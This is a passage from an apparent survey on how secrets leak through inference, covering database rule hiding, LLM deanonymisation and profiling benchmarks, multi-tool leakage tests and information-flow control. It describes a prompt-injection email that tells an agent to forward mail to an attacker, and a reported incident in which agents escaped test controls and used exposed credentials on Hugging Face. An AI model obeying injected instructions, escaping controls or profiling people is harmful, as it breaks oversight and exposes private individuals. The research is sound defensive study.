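Limiting the sample size does not help when a single document reveals the secret. The theory behind the limit applies to people who learn general rules from examples. One order for a part that only the secret aircraft uses is enough to identify the base, as with Hinke and Delugach's secret radar. Clifton therefore requires the owner to clear each item separately and check for exact dependencies before releasing a sample. Acme could release one document in 10,000 and still expose its sponsor if that document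 were a memo about Northgate's engineers visiting the desert project. A language model can also apply what it learned in training to one permitted document, without mining the rest.

### Hiding particular rules

An owner who knows which rules are sensitive can also alter the data so that mining programs do not report them. Mikhail Atallah and colleagues studied this in *Disclosure Limitation of Sensitive Rules* (1999). Mining programs usually ignore rules below a minimum support or confidence, so the owner can hide a rule by lowering its support or confidence below that minimum.

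Suppose that a LOW user's program reports rules with at least 3% support and 60% confidence. Acme could hide the lamp rule in two ways:

- **Lower the support.** Acme deletes the lamp from the records of four Northgate projects. Five of the 200 projects now match the rule, so its support falls from 4.5% to 2.5%.
- **Lower the confidence.** Acme adds the lamp to the records of four projects that never bought it. Nine of 16 lamp projects now belong to Northgate, so the confidence falls from 75% to about 56%.

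Both methods can affect other rules. Suppose eight of the twelve lamp projects needed a darkroom, and that Acme's facilities staff use this pattern to plan ahead. If three of the four deletions are from projects that needed darkrooms, the support for the darkroom rule falls from 4% to 2.5%, and the program no longer reports it.

False purchases can create false rules. Suppose Eastvale sponsored nine of the projects, two of which bought the lamp. If Acme records the four false purchases under other Eastvale projects, six of the nine appear to have bought it. The program then reports that Eastvale's projects usually buy the lamp, with 3% support and 67% confidence.

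Atallah and colleagues wanted to hide sensitive patterns while affecting other patterns as little as possible. They proved that finding the best set of changes is NP-hard, so no known efficient method always finds it. One record can contribute to many patterns, so the best change for hiding one may be a poor choice for the whole database. In practice, database owners have to use approximate methods.

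Whether a rule stays hidden also depends on the settings of the adversary's program. After Acme deletes the four lamps, an adversary who lowers the minimum support to 2% will find the lamp rule again, still with 62.5% confidence. Acme also has to know about the lamp rule before it can hide it. Clifton points out that his own method, by contrast, does not require a list of sensitive rules.

### From preventing mining to protecting individuals

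Data mining spread quickly, as Frawley and colleagues had expected. In his 2007 slides *Is Privacy Still an Issue for Data Mining?*, Clifton dates fast mining of association rules to 1994 and, tentatively, the commercial product Intelligent Miner to 1995. Clifton and Marks had hoped for an intermediate solution that would let companies share data without letting others mine it, but most later research had a different aim.

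That research became known as privacy-preserving data mining, and its first two papers appeared in 2000. Agrawal and Srikant proposed adding random changes to individual values while still letting a program estimate the overall pattern. Lindell and Pinkas proposed cryptographic methods that let two organisations mine their combined records without revealing those records to each other. Both papers assumed that each organisation held complete records about different people. By 2002, researchers also had a method for organisations that hold different information about the same people.

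Clifton and Marks had tried to prevent mining, but the new field tried to make it safe. By 2002 Clifton himself argued in *Privacy, Security, and Data Mining* that privacy constraints need not prevent mining, because its purpose is to produce summaries. The National Academies' *Federal Statistics, Multiple Data Sources, and Privacy Protection* (2017) gives the example of a medical study. The study may show that smoking causes cancer, but it should not reveal anything about a participant that readers could not learn about someone outside the study.

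Seven years after the first papers, Singh and Liu reported in *Data Mining in Security, Surveillance, and Privacy Protection* that industrial applications of these methods were still quite rare. They attributed this to the methods themselves, which were ad hoc, needed a lot of computation, and lacked the formal theory found in databases and security. Differential privacy has since provided a formal guarantee, but it would still let Dedtrees learn that people who buy skim milk tend to buy Green paper.

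## How well language models infer personal facts from text

A language model has already learned many patterns in training, so unlike a data mining program, it can draw conclusions about one person from a few sentences. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Reddit user who complains about always getting stuck at a certain intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". Although the comment doesn't name a city, OpenAI's GPT-4 concludes that the writer comes from Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn.

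Researchers use the term attribute inference for guessing personal facts about someone from text. To measure how well a model does this, they give it someone's writing, ask it to guess an attribute such as home city or income, and compare the guess with the known answer. In the hardest version, the model has to guess the writer's name.

Models can also repeat personal details they memorised in training. Such leaks are limited to what the training data contained, while inference works on any text someone gives the model, including text written after training. The two can overlap, because a model may recognise a person it read about in training.

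### The Reddit study and later tests

Staab and colleagues collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and spent about 112 hours labelling the users' age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth. They then tested how well nine models could infer the same attributes. The best model was right 85% of the time on its first guess and 95% of the time within three guesses. The researchers estimated that the models cost 1/100 as much as human labellers and took 1/240 of the time.

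The 85% is a share of the labels for which the labellers found enough evidence, not of all the facts about a user. Eight attributes for 520 people make 4,160 possible labels, and only 1,184 had enough evidence. The labellers rated nearly three quarters of those at the two easiest of five difficulty levels. Sex made up 26% of the labels, and a random guess at sex is right half the time, whereas a random guess at a city would almost always be wrong. On the other hand, the labellers could see which forum each comment came from and search the web in difficult cases, and the models could do neither. A check for memorised text found only a few common web addresses and quotations.

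Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, repeated the 2023 method with newer models. They also tested their own system, AutoProfiler, in which several copies of a model divide the work and check the results. The test material was a set of comments that models had written in the roles of 300 invented people. These are the percentages of correct answers:

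| Attribute | Commercial detection tool | 2023 method, GPT-4 | 2023 method, GPT-5 | AutoProfiler, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 21.2 | 69.4 | 71.9 | 84.8 |
| Education | 41.3 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 83.5 |
| Income | 26.2 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 78.9 |
| Location | 29.5 | 80.0 | 84.5 | 89.7 |
| Occupation | 40.7 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 97.5 |
| Place of birth | 62.8 | 88.0 | 89.4 | 94.8 |
| Relationship status | 48.2 | 79.2 | 81.5 | 92.5 |
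| Sex | 67.4 | 92.8 | 93.2 | 95.7 |

Replacing GPT-4 with GPT-5 improved the 2023 method by less than five points on every attribute. Dividing up the work helped more, by up to 19 points for occupation. The detection tool looks for explicit personal details, so it is a weak baseline and doesn't show how well random guessing would do. A model may also be better at interpreting clues that another model planted than clues in real people's writing.

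Du and colleagues therefore also ran AutoProfiler on 250 real Reddit users. With GPT-4, it inferred an average of 86 attributes per user. The true answers were unknown, so two of the researchers judged a sample of 1,000 inferences and counted one as correct only if both agreed. They accepted every inference that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence, which was 98% of the sample. Their judgments show that the comments supported these inferences, which could still be false. The users were also among the most active on the site, with an average of 857 posts and comments in five months.

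The Twitter results are easier to check. Du and colleagues masked names, places and organisations in tweets by 100 doctoral students, most of whom had only a few hundred followers. They then compared the attributes GPT-4 inferred with the students' own web pages, and 90% were correct. GPT-4 took about 30 seconds per profile and cost $0.59. A person would take roughly an hour and, by their estimate, cost 50 times as much.

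They also report that GPT-4 could name 95 of the 100 most-followed people on Twitter from profiles built with GPT-5. This is much easier than naming an ordinary user, because GPT-4 had the information that each person was a famous public figure.

### Building a profile from a name

An investigator may instead start with a name and look for everything else. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, divide what such a search can find into three levels:

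- Direct identifiable information appears openly in a source, such as an email address on a homepage.
- Contextually inferred information follows from one source that does not state it, as in the hook turn example.
- Aggregated mosaic information emerges only from several sources together.

The third level resembles a compilation under U.S. classification rules. Sixty survey participants rated the levels as increasingly invasive, but disagreed about whether looking up public information invades privacy at all.

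Chen and colleagues built a program that searches the web for a person, given only a name and an employer or university. They tried it on 30 authors of computer science papers, who had agreed to take part, and had three doctoral students do the same job by hand:

| Investigator | Facts per person | Correct facts | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 minutes |
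| Program with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Program with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Doctoral students | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |

Gemini cost under $3 but took 21 minutes, slightly longer than the students. The paper's abstract pairs that cost with a time of 10 minutes or less and over 90% accuracy. Gemini found six times as many facts as the students, but it made about seven errors per profile. GPT-4.1 made about 21, and the students made none. Someone who bought a model-written profile would not know which facts were wrong.

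Almost all of this information came from the web. Without a search tool, four of the five models tested got no facts right, and the fifth got 7% right. Chen and colleagues chose academics because a lot of information about them is public, and regard the results as a likely upper limit. The 93% also combines all three levels, although copying a job title from a homepage is easier than drawing a correct conclusion from several sources.

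A second test had a better source of correct answers because the volunteers checked their own profiles. GPT-4.1 found about 68 facts for each of thirty people from varied backgrounds, and they confirmed 92% of them. One volunteer had posted from cafés near work in one city, at weekends from another city, and from expensive restaurants in both. The program inferred the weekly journey between the cities, the location of the family home and a range for the person's wealth. The volunteer was shocked and confirmed all of this. Victoria Ashby's example of cargo movements works the same way.

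### Naming the person behind a text

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. The following month, Li (2026) reported in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* that widely available models with web search could link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. These links revealed the names of the works' authors and in some cases identified the interviewee uniquely.

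In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. Their system proposed names for 11 of them, and the researchers judged nine of those names to be correct.

Both tests concentrated on people whose work is public and easy to describe. The identification rate is much lower across all 1,250 interviews, most of which are with other professionals. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's method to the full set and found verifiable evidence of identity in 53 interviews, or 4%. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, found 43. Nobody outside Anthropic has a list of the interviewees, so all these figures depend on the researchers' judgement of what counts as a match.

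To get known answers, Lermen and colleagues used 338 people on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, and had a model with web search look for each person. It named 226 correctly, named the wrong person in 25 cases and otherwise gave no answer. Two measures describe this result:

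- Precision is the proportion of the names given that are right. Here it is 226/251, or 90%.
- Recall is the proportion of all the people that the system names correctly. Here it is 226/338, or 67%.

Each search cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues estimate, without a timed comparison, that the same work could take a human investigator hours.

One study compared a system built on language models with an older method for identifying people from their film ratings, adapted to compare jobs, cities and schools. Given 987 LinkedIn profiles and about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, the language-model system matched 45% of the profiles at 99% precision, while the older method matched 0.1%. Random matching would be right about once in 89,000 attempts, so chance does not explain either result.

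Lermen and colleagues accept that recall is probably too high, because people who link their accounts publicly are not trying to hide. Recall was much lower, 2.8% at 99% precision, when they divided Reddit users' comments about films into two sets by forum and tried to match the sets from film reviews alone. At 90% precision, the system matched 3% of users who had mentioned only one film in both sets and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

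### What models already know about the subject

Wen and Li got known answers in a different way, by having a model write 822 artificial interviews based on public information about real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real ones. Wen and Li then tested 15 combinations of model and settings, including several models released in 2026. The best five each identified 47% to 48% of the people.

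Three models that anyone can download, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees without searching the web. The interviews were new and did not contain the names, so the models were not just repeating memorised text. They must have combined clues in the interviews with knowledge of these people from training. Disconnecting a model from the web therefore removes only part of the risk for people described in its training data.

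Everyone in the test had chosen to make their identity and work public. Wen and Li warn that their figures do not measure how many people in the general population a model could identify.

### How far to trust a model's confidence

A model that often names the wrong person can still be dangerous if its confidence ratings indicate which answers are likely to be right. In Wen and Li's test, only 18% to 45% of the names proposed by the six strongest systems were right. Among the names that a system marked "High" or "Very High" confidence, 89% to 97% were right.

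The accuracy of these labels varies by model and by whether the model can search the web. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97% of the time when its confidence was "Very High" but only 44% when it was "High". When DeepSeek-V4 Flash's confidence was "Very High", it was right 99% of the time with web search but only 55% without it.

Precision also depends on whether there is anyone to find. Most tests include only people who have a match, but many real accounts belong to people with no other public profile. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this. Let π be the proportion of accounts that have a match. For accounts with a match, let *T* be the proportion that the system names correctly and *M* the proportion that it names wrongly. For accounts without a match, let *F* be the proportion for which it names somebody anyway. Then:

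precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

Suppose *T* is 50%, and *M* and *F* are both 2%. If every account has a match, precision is 0.50/0.52, or 96%. If only one account in 100 has a match, precision falls to 0.005/0.025, or 20%, so four out of five names the system gives are wrong even though its error rates haven't changed.

A system can compensate by answering only when it is extremely confident. Lermen and colleagues calculate that theirs could still achieve 90% precision and at least 9% recall if only one account in 10,000 had a match, but their test was too small to confirm this. To reach 90% precision at 9% recall, the system could wrongly name no more than about one in a million of the people who have no match. The test included only about 5,000 such people, so finding no errors among them cannot establish an error rate that low. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their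 estimates vary widely when matches are rare.

### Personal inferences as inference channels

In Garvey, Lunt and Stickel's scheme for databases, most of these inferences are probabilistic channels that depend on outside knowledge. Someone who mentions a hook turn might only be visiting Melbourne, so the comment does not prove that they live there. One such visitor is enough for Marks's test to ignore the inference. Attributes can also combine into what the SRI group called an "almost key". Du and colleagues used location, occupation, education and gender to narrow one Reddit user down to a single LinkedIn profile, much as Sweeney had identified Governor Weld.

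A model's stated confidence gives an estimate of how likely such an inference is to be right, if someone has first checked that model's confidence against known answers under the same conditions. If Acme treated any inference more than 50% likely to be right as a channel, an inference that Gemini 3.1 Pro rated "High" would fall below the limit, and one it rated "Very High" would exceed it.

Removing names does little to close these channels. Wen and Li masked the names of people, places and organisations in 143 interviews that at least one system had identified. Average accuracy fell only from 75% to 62%, because a job, a project and a period of time can together identify someone without any names. Replacing true details with plausible false ones, which works like a cover story, reduced accuracy to 34%. Some models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview but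 treated them as transcription errors.

Telling the models not to identify anyone reduced accuracy further, to 22%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, its searches had already found that name. In 58%, the answer still gave distinguishing details that might let a reader identify the person.

### The harm from wrong inferences

Research on database secrecy mostly concerned users who reach true conclusions. Under Denning's definition, a false belief is not an inference problem. Clifton even treated errors as protection when he limited sample size.

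This is reasonable if the secret is which base supports an aircraft, but less so if the adversary is looking for a person, because a wrong answer may point to someone else. In some of Wen and Li's tests, the right person appeared in the search results but the model gave a different answer. In 82% of these cases, it named someone who had nothing to do with the interview. Wen and Li therefore argue that a defence which redirects an attacker to an unrelated person only shifts the harm to that person. At the error rate in the Hacker News test, a search for the owners of 10,000 accounts would name the wrong person about 740 times.

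Wrong inferences can do similar damage. If an assistant tells a manager that an employee is probably pregnant or seriously ill, the employee may lose a promotion whether or not the inference is correct. Keeping her medical records secret does not prevent this, and she may have to disclose them to show that the assistant was wrong.

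## Conclusions drawn across several permitted sources

Many of the personal inferences above start from one person's writing, sometimes a single comment. The Acme deduction needs two documents, neither of which names the sponsor. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) listed this kind of inference as a future risk, suggesting that a model might triangulate data to reveal a military strategy or a business secret. There was little evidence then of how likely this was. Since late 2025, researchers have built tests in which a model can reach the conclusion only by combining several sources.

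### Cases that no single source gives away

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More*, tested assistants that collect information by calling software tools, such as a document search or an account lookup. They first released the work in December 2025 and have since revised it with new models and results. The revised benchmark has 1,000 invented cases, each constructed backwards from a secret:

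1. The researchers choose a sensitive conclusion, using a list drawn from 65 laws, regulations and policies.
2. They split the evidence for it into two to five fragments. Each fragment goes into what a different tool returns, along with information that an ordinary task requires.
3. They add unrelated tools to bring the total to six.
4. They write a request that needs all the essential returns but does not ask for the conclusion.

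A language model then checks that none of the six returns supports the conclusion alone and that the essential returns support it together. A further check is meant to confirm that the case needs that many returns. These conditions resemble the ones Lunt gives for an aggregation problem.

The assistant sees the request and descriptions of the six tools, chooses which to use, and writes an answer from what they return. Another model judges whether the answer states or clearly implies the secret conclusion. The researchers reviewed 30% of the benchmark by hand and agreed with that model's judgments about 90% of the time.

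In one case, a user wants a note confirming that a marker in a document and an account record belong to the same support workflow. The user asks for identifiers to be left out. Two tools return what the assistant needs:

- The document search shows that a certain record contains a coded marker. It does not show whose record it is.
- The account lookup links the same record to a person, whom it identifies only by a code. It also explains that the marker means a "packet endpoint addressing signal in a network trace", but not whether the marker occurs in this record.

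Together, the two records show that this person's communications have left signals in a network trace. The user needs to know only that the records match. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 confirmed the match and left out the marker's meaning. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B also confirmed the match but repeated the meaning, although the account record included an instruction not to copy it into the note.

This is easier than the desert airfield deduction because the shared record number works like a foreign key. The document search also returns the hint "packet endpoint route marker", so the account lookup mainly adds the link to a person. Qwen3-32B could have leaked the meaning by copying too much, without inferring anything. The benchmark's leak rate therefore counts unwanted inferences together with failures to leave out a detail.

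### How often assistants reveal the conclusion

Six models completed an average of 98.0% of the tasks and revealed the secret conclusion in 88.6% of cases. GPT-5.4 had the lowest leak rate, 86.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro the highest, 90.6%. The rate rose with the number of returns needed:

| Returns needed | Tasks completed (%) | Conclusion revealed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3 | 78.7 |
| 3 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
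| 4 | 97.1 | 91.4 |
| 5 | 99.2 | 93.4 |

Database researchers had expected longer inferences to be less dangerous because users were less likely to make them. The benchmark suggests that splitting a secret into more pieces gives little protection if an ordinary task brings all the pieces together. It does not show that models make longer inferences more easily, since an answer based on five returns may simply contain more detail.

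Qiao and colleagues warn that their figures do not estimate how often assistants leak in everyday use, because every case contains a secret for the assistant to find. The wording of the cases also matters. Qwen3-32B revealed the conclusion in 88.7% of the main cases, but in 78.4% of a separate set of 500 that shared less wording with the conclusion and used more indirect evidence. Most of the cases are about individuals, and only 100 of the 1,000 concern proprietary or confidential information. The leak rate for those 100 was 87.8%.

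When the researchers let four of the models reason step by step before answering, the average leak rate fell from 89.4% to 81.4%. But the conclusion appeared in the written reasoning 82.4% of the time, and in 11% of runs it appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. An assistant that shows its reasoning to a LOW user can therefore leak a secret that its answer leaves out.

Instructing models to protect privacy had mixed results. In the December 2025 version, which tested eight models, an instruction reduced the average leak rate from 90.24% to 46.58%. In the revised version, the best of three instructions reduced the rate only to 86.7% without step-by-step reasoning and to 69.8% with it. The instruction that produced the 69.8% rate told models to report only what the task needed, and it also reduced the share of completed tasks from 97.9% to 94.2%. The two versions are not directly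 comparable, but the later results make it harder to rely on instructions alone.

Training helped more than instructions did when the models were not reasoning step by step. Qiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 1,500 examples of safe, useful answers and 1,800 pairs of good and bad answers. On the separate set of 500 cases, its leak rate fell from 78.4% to a still high 64.8%, while its task completion rate fell only from 98.8% to 97.4%.

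An assistant may also collect information that its answer does not reveal. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) describes a retailer's assistant that has to report a customer's loyalty points and delivery status. The assistant also looks up her purchases, which include prenatal vitamins, maternity clothing and baby furniture. The records contain no mention of pregnancy. The test separately scores whether the assistant retrieved the purchases, mentioned a likely pregnancy in its answer, or revealed it in reply to a later question. In Denning's terms, the assistant and its user have separate KNOWN sets, and a follow-up question can add a fact from the assistant's set to the user's.

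### What a research agent's web searches reveal

In the cases so far, the assistant's user learns the secret. Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026), in *MosaicLeaks*, studied a leak to an outsider instead. An agent answers questions by searching a company's private documents and the web, and its user is allowed to read everything it finds. The outsider, such as the search provider, sees the agent's web queries in order but not the private documents or the answers.

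The benchmark contains 1,001 chains of questions in which later questions depend on earlier answers. In one example, the agent has to find how much traffic grew in 2020 at Lee's Market, an invented company. It searches the web for this twice, although the answer, 15%, is in a private document. The answer to the next question is in a public document that mentions 15%, so the agent searches for that figure. An observer who sees all three queries can infer that the company's traffic grew by 15%.

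A language model plays the observer. Given only the queries, it tries to guess what the agent is researching, to answer questions about the company's private facts, and to state such facts without being asked about them. A chain counts towards the main leak rate if the observer gets at least one private fact wholly or partly right. The researchers tested six models on 344 chains about a single company, with and without an instruction to avoid leaks:

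| Model | Chains answered correctly (%) | Leak rate (%) | Leak rate with instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B-IT | 63.6 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| Chroma Context-1 | 15.2 | 19.1 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.4 | 33.4 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 48.7 | 34.0 | 25.5 |
| StepFun-3.5-Flash | 51.4 | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 52.4 | 42.9 | 34.8 |

The most accurate model leaked the least, so accuracy does not require leaking. But when Gurung and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct only to do the research better, its accuracy rose from 48.7% to 59.3% and its leak rate rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. It made about twice as many web queries, which gave the observer more information to draw inferences from.

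The researchers then added a penalty for leaking. A classifier estimates the probability, *P*, that a set of queries reveals private information. Let *w* be the agent's newest batch of queries and *W* the recent queries including that batch. The training calculates two costs and uses the larger one as the penalty:

direct cost = max(0, *P*(*w*) − 0.5)

mosaic cost = max(0, *P*(*W*) − max(*P*(*W* without *w*), 0.5))

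Suppose the probability of a leak is 40% from the earlier queries, 30% from the new batch alone, and 80% from both together. The direct cost is 0, but the mosaic cost is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. This penalty discourages batches that have no direct cost but make a leak much more likely when combined with earlier queries.

With this penalty, the model answered 58.1% of chains correctly and its leak rate fell to 6.5%. Training with only the direct cost left a leak rate of 15.1%, so judging each batch separately missed part of the problem. The model learned to put less private detail in its searches. Queries that named the company fell from 42.9% to 16.8% of the total, and those that contained a percentage fell from 17.3% to 5.3%.

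StepFun-3.5-Flash played the observer, judged the results, wrote the list of private facts and labelled the classifier's training data, so the agent might have learned to satisfy that one model. To check this, the researchers replaced it with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 as observer and judge for 100 chains. The leak rates were higher, but training with the penalty still reduced them, from 52.0% to 14.3%. Opus 4.7 could still guess what the trained agent was researching in 75.7% of the chains. If Acme's agent were researching a planned merger with Northgate, the subject of the searches would itself be the secret.

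Gurung and colleagues describe their test as a stress test. The observer sees every query, and the researchers kept only web questions for which at least one of a model's sample searches included the private answer. Some leaks also don't require combining queries, because a single query may name the company and describe its private business.

A check on the user's clearance cannot prevent this leak, because the user is cleared. Bell and LaPadula's \*-property applies here, since a web query writes information to a place where uncleared people can read it. Enforced strictly, the rule would forbid the agent to search the web after reading a private document. A less drastic remedy is to delete names, figures and other identifying details from each query. Deleting every such detail that the software recognised reduced the untrained model's leak rate from 34.0% to 3.8%, but also reduced its accuracy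 from 48.7% to 42.5%.

### Joining facts during training

A model can also combine documents during training. Suppose Acme trained a model on travel claims, each giving the distance from a codenamed test site to one named town. No single claim reveals the site's location, but the distances together determine it. The trained model might be able to name the location even with none of the claims in its input.

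*Connecting the Dots* (2024) reported this ability in five artificial tasks. After training on data that only hinted at a fact, models could state the fact directly and use it in other tasks, without writing out any reasoning. In some cases, models succeeded after this training but failed when they received the same examples in their input. GPT-4 did better than the older GPT-3.5.

Later research found related abilities. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes how models use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later, much as a database user fills a gap in a proof with outside knowledge. It also reviews evidence that models can describe behaviour they were trained to show, and that they absorb more from sources that other training data shows to be reliable. If the same is true of company documents, a model might absorb less from a cover story that invoices and travel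 claims contradict.

These experiments show that documents can reveal a secret this way, but not how often ordinary company documents would. *Connecting the Dots* called for more realistic tasks. The risk still matters to anyone who trains an assistant on internal files, because software that drops HIGH passages before a LOW user's question reaches the model cannot remove a conclusion the model has already learned.

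### Guessing and reading in tests of company secrets

A correct answer about a company does not prove that its documents gave the answer away. Al Ameen (2026), in *Reading Is Not Leaking*, wrote 128 questions that a competitor or investor might ask and applied them to sixteen invented firms. Six readers, four of them language models, tried to answer from the firms' public records. Al Ameen divides a reader's score into two parts:

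score = *L* × *R* + *G*

*L* is the share of questions whose answers the record states or implies, and *R* is the share of those that the reader gets right. *G* is the share of all questions that the reader gets right without support in the record. Suppose the record states or implies the answers to 20 out of 100 questions. A reader that gets 15 of those right and correctly guesses the answers to another 25 scores 40%, although the record leaks only 20%.

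In this test, always guessing the most common answer was right for 479 of the 1,842 answers scored, or 26%. Al Ameen's program was right 512 times, but 465 of those answers were guesses of this kind. In 359 cases, the guess was "no", for instance to whether the firm was about to be acquired. Firms do not announce that nobody is buying them, so a correct "no" reveals nothing about the records.

For 56 of the 128 questions, none of the six readers gave a correct answer for any firm. These included who ultimately owned the firm, which company it planned to acquire, and how many months its cash would last. This suggests that many company secrets are harder to infer than the tool benchmark's leak rates might imply. But adding the latest reader reduced the number of questions no reader got right from 61 to 56, and a stronger model might reduce it further. The firms are also synthetic, and Al Ameen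 used them repeatedly while developing the program.

Acme could not determine how much its assistant leaks from either benchmark alone. The tool benchmark measures how often an assistant reveals a conclusion that the records are known to support. Acme would also need to know how many of its protected facts its LOW documents support, and to subtract what anyone could guess without those documents.

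### Permission failures and real incidents

Some leaks from company assistants are direct disclosures, not inferences. If an assistant quotes the sponsor's name from a HIGH contract that someone stored in an open folder, Acme can fix the leak by correcting the folder's permissions. Correcting them would not help if the assistant had inferred the name from LOW documents.

Much of the research on permissions concerns systems that retrieve material the user is not authorised to see. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of protections for document assistants, cites a test in which systems that retrieved passages before checking permissions exposed unauthorised material in 86.1% of queries. In another study, enforcing permissions in the database engine reduced leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero across 1,000 queries. The survey points out that preventing all unauthorised retrieval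 does not show what happens when the user is authorised.

*ACCESS DENIED INC* (2025) comes closer to an office setting. It tests whether models follow a company's rules about who may see which data, such as managers' salaries. It also warns that a model may be able to piece together something sensitive as harmless passages accumulate. But it counts a model as successful if it gives the requested information only to authorised users, so it too tests direct disclosure. None of these tests uses a real company's documents together with its employees' actual permissions.

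KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, propose a legal definition of harm caused by a combination of steps. Each step must be lawful on its own and necessary to the result, and the result must break the rules of the setting where someone first shared the information. In their invented example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell an insurer about the illness. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations helps the survivor with the insurance form. Its draft never mentions cancer but refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break, and the insurer's software rates the applicant as a higher risk.

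They also discuss a real incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped the controls on an internal cybersecurity test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used exposed login details to reach private data. Because this access was unauthorised, the incident is not evidence that assistants infer secrets from permitted documents.

The examples of inference across sources in these studies are all artificial. None is a case in which an assistant in everyday use revealed a company's secret by combining documents that its user was allowed to read. Such a case would be hard to notice, because the access log would list only permitted documents and the user might not realise that the answer contained a secret.

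## Why permission checks and label tracking miss inferred conclusions

Suppose Acme's document assistant has two safeguards. It retrieves only documents the user may open, and it labels each answer with the least upper bound of its sources' labels, as a multilevel database labels a calculated result. Let *c* be the user's clearance and *d*₁ to *d*ₙ the documents used to produce an answer.

1. The filter ensures that label(*d*ᵢ) ≤ *c* for every document.
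2. The label of the answer is the least upper bound of label(*d*₁), …, label(*d*ₙ).
3. *c* dominates all of these labels, and the least upper bound is the lowest class that does, so label(answer) ≤ *c*.

The user who asked is therefore allowed to read every answer. An answer's label matters only if the answer goes to someone else, or if the assistant has read something this user was not allowed to read.

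### Three LOW documents that name a client

Acme has a project called Juniper, and the identity of its client is HIGH. Three LOW documents bear on it:

| Document | Contents |
|---|---|
| Travel claims | Ahmed and Costa visited Juniper's client on 3 March, 17 March and 14 April. |
| Invoice calendar | Acme invoiced Northgate and Westmoor on 4 March, 18 March and 15 April, and Eastvale on 31 March and 30 April. |
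| Site access list | Ahmed and Costa have passes for the Northgate and Eastvale sites only. |

Acme's staff know that the company invoices a client the day after a visit. The claims and the calendar together leave Northgate and Westmoor as candidates, while the claims and the access list leave Northgate and Eastvale. The calendar and the access list don't mention Juniper. Only someone with all three documents can conclude that the client is Northgate.

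If a LOW user asks for a summary of Juniper's travel, the assistant may retrieve all three and add that the trips were to Northgate. All three sources are LOW, so label tracking marks the answer LOW. If the assistant had copied the same sentence from the contract, the answer would be marked HIGH. Label tracking gives the answer the least upper bound of its sources' labels, which is correct only if no combination of sources is more sensitive than its most sensitive member.

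A security officer who noticed this combination could label one of the three documents HIGH, as in Lin's method, but the label rule does not detect such combinations.

### What information-flow control guarantees

Information-flow control carries labels through a program along with the data and blocks any output that the labels forbid. Since 2025, researchers have applied it to agents, which are language models that call software tools to carry out a task. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Each tool result in FIDES has a label that gives its authorised readers and whether its source is trusted. Whatever the model reads adds its label to the model's context. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks two rules:

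- An action with consequences may go ahead only if nothing untrusted has influenced it.
- Data may leave through a channel, such as an email, only if everyone who can read that channel may read the data.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One email contains a prompt injection, an instruction to send the user's top email to an attacker. The model may obey it, but the email's label has made the context untrusted, so the code blocks the message. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every such attack in AgentDojo, a standard test. It also completed 8% more tasks than a simpler agent under the same enforcement when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

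The formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, means that if the same sequence of steps is run on two sets of stored data that differ only in their HIGH parts, the LOW results are identical. The guarantee does not cover what an observer learns from the agent's choice of steps. For instance, an agent that reads the HIGH contract and then looks up flights to Northgate's town reveals something by choosing that search. Costa and colleagues considered non-interference, a stricter property that covers such choices too, but rejected it as impractical because it would essentially forbid any tool call that writes LOW data after one that may have read HIGH data.

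The Juniper answer satisfies even the stricter property. If Acme changed the client's name in the HIGH contract, the assistant would still read the same three LOW documents and answer "Northgate". No HIGH data has flowed anywhere, so a system that tracks flows detects no violation. FIDES would not normally check the answer anyway, since by default it treats replies to the user as harmless and applies its rules to tool calls.

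However, the second rule would stop the leak through web queries that Gurung and colleagues studied, because the search provider is not authorised to read the private documents.

FIDES makes an exception for answers that carry little information. A separate model, which has no tools, can inspect sensitive text and return only yes or no. The label records the type "yes or no", and a policy may release the result because it contains at most one bit. But labels for these types combine by the same least-upper-bound rule, so two yes-or-no answers together still have the type "yes or no", although they can carry two bits. Three answers are enough to identify one of eight clients. To prevent this, a policy would have to count the answers as well as check their type.

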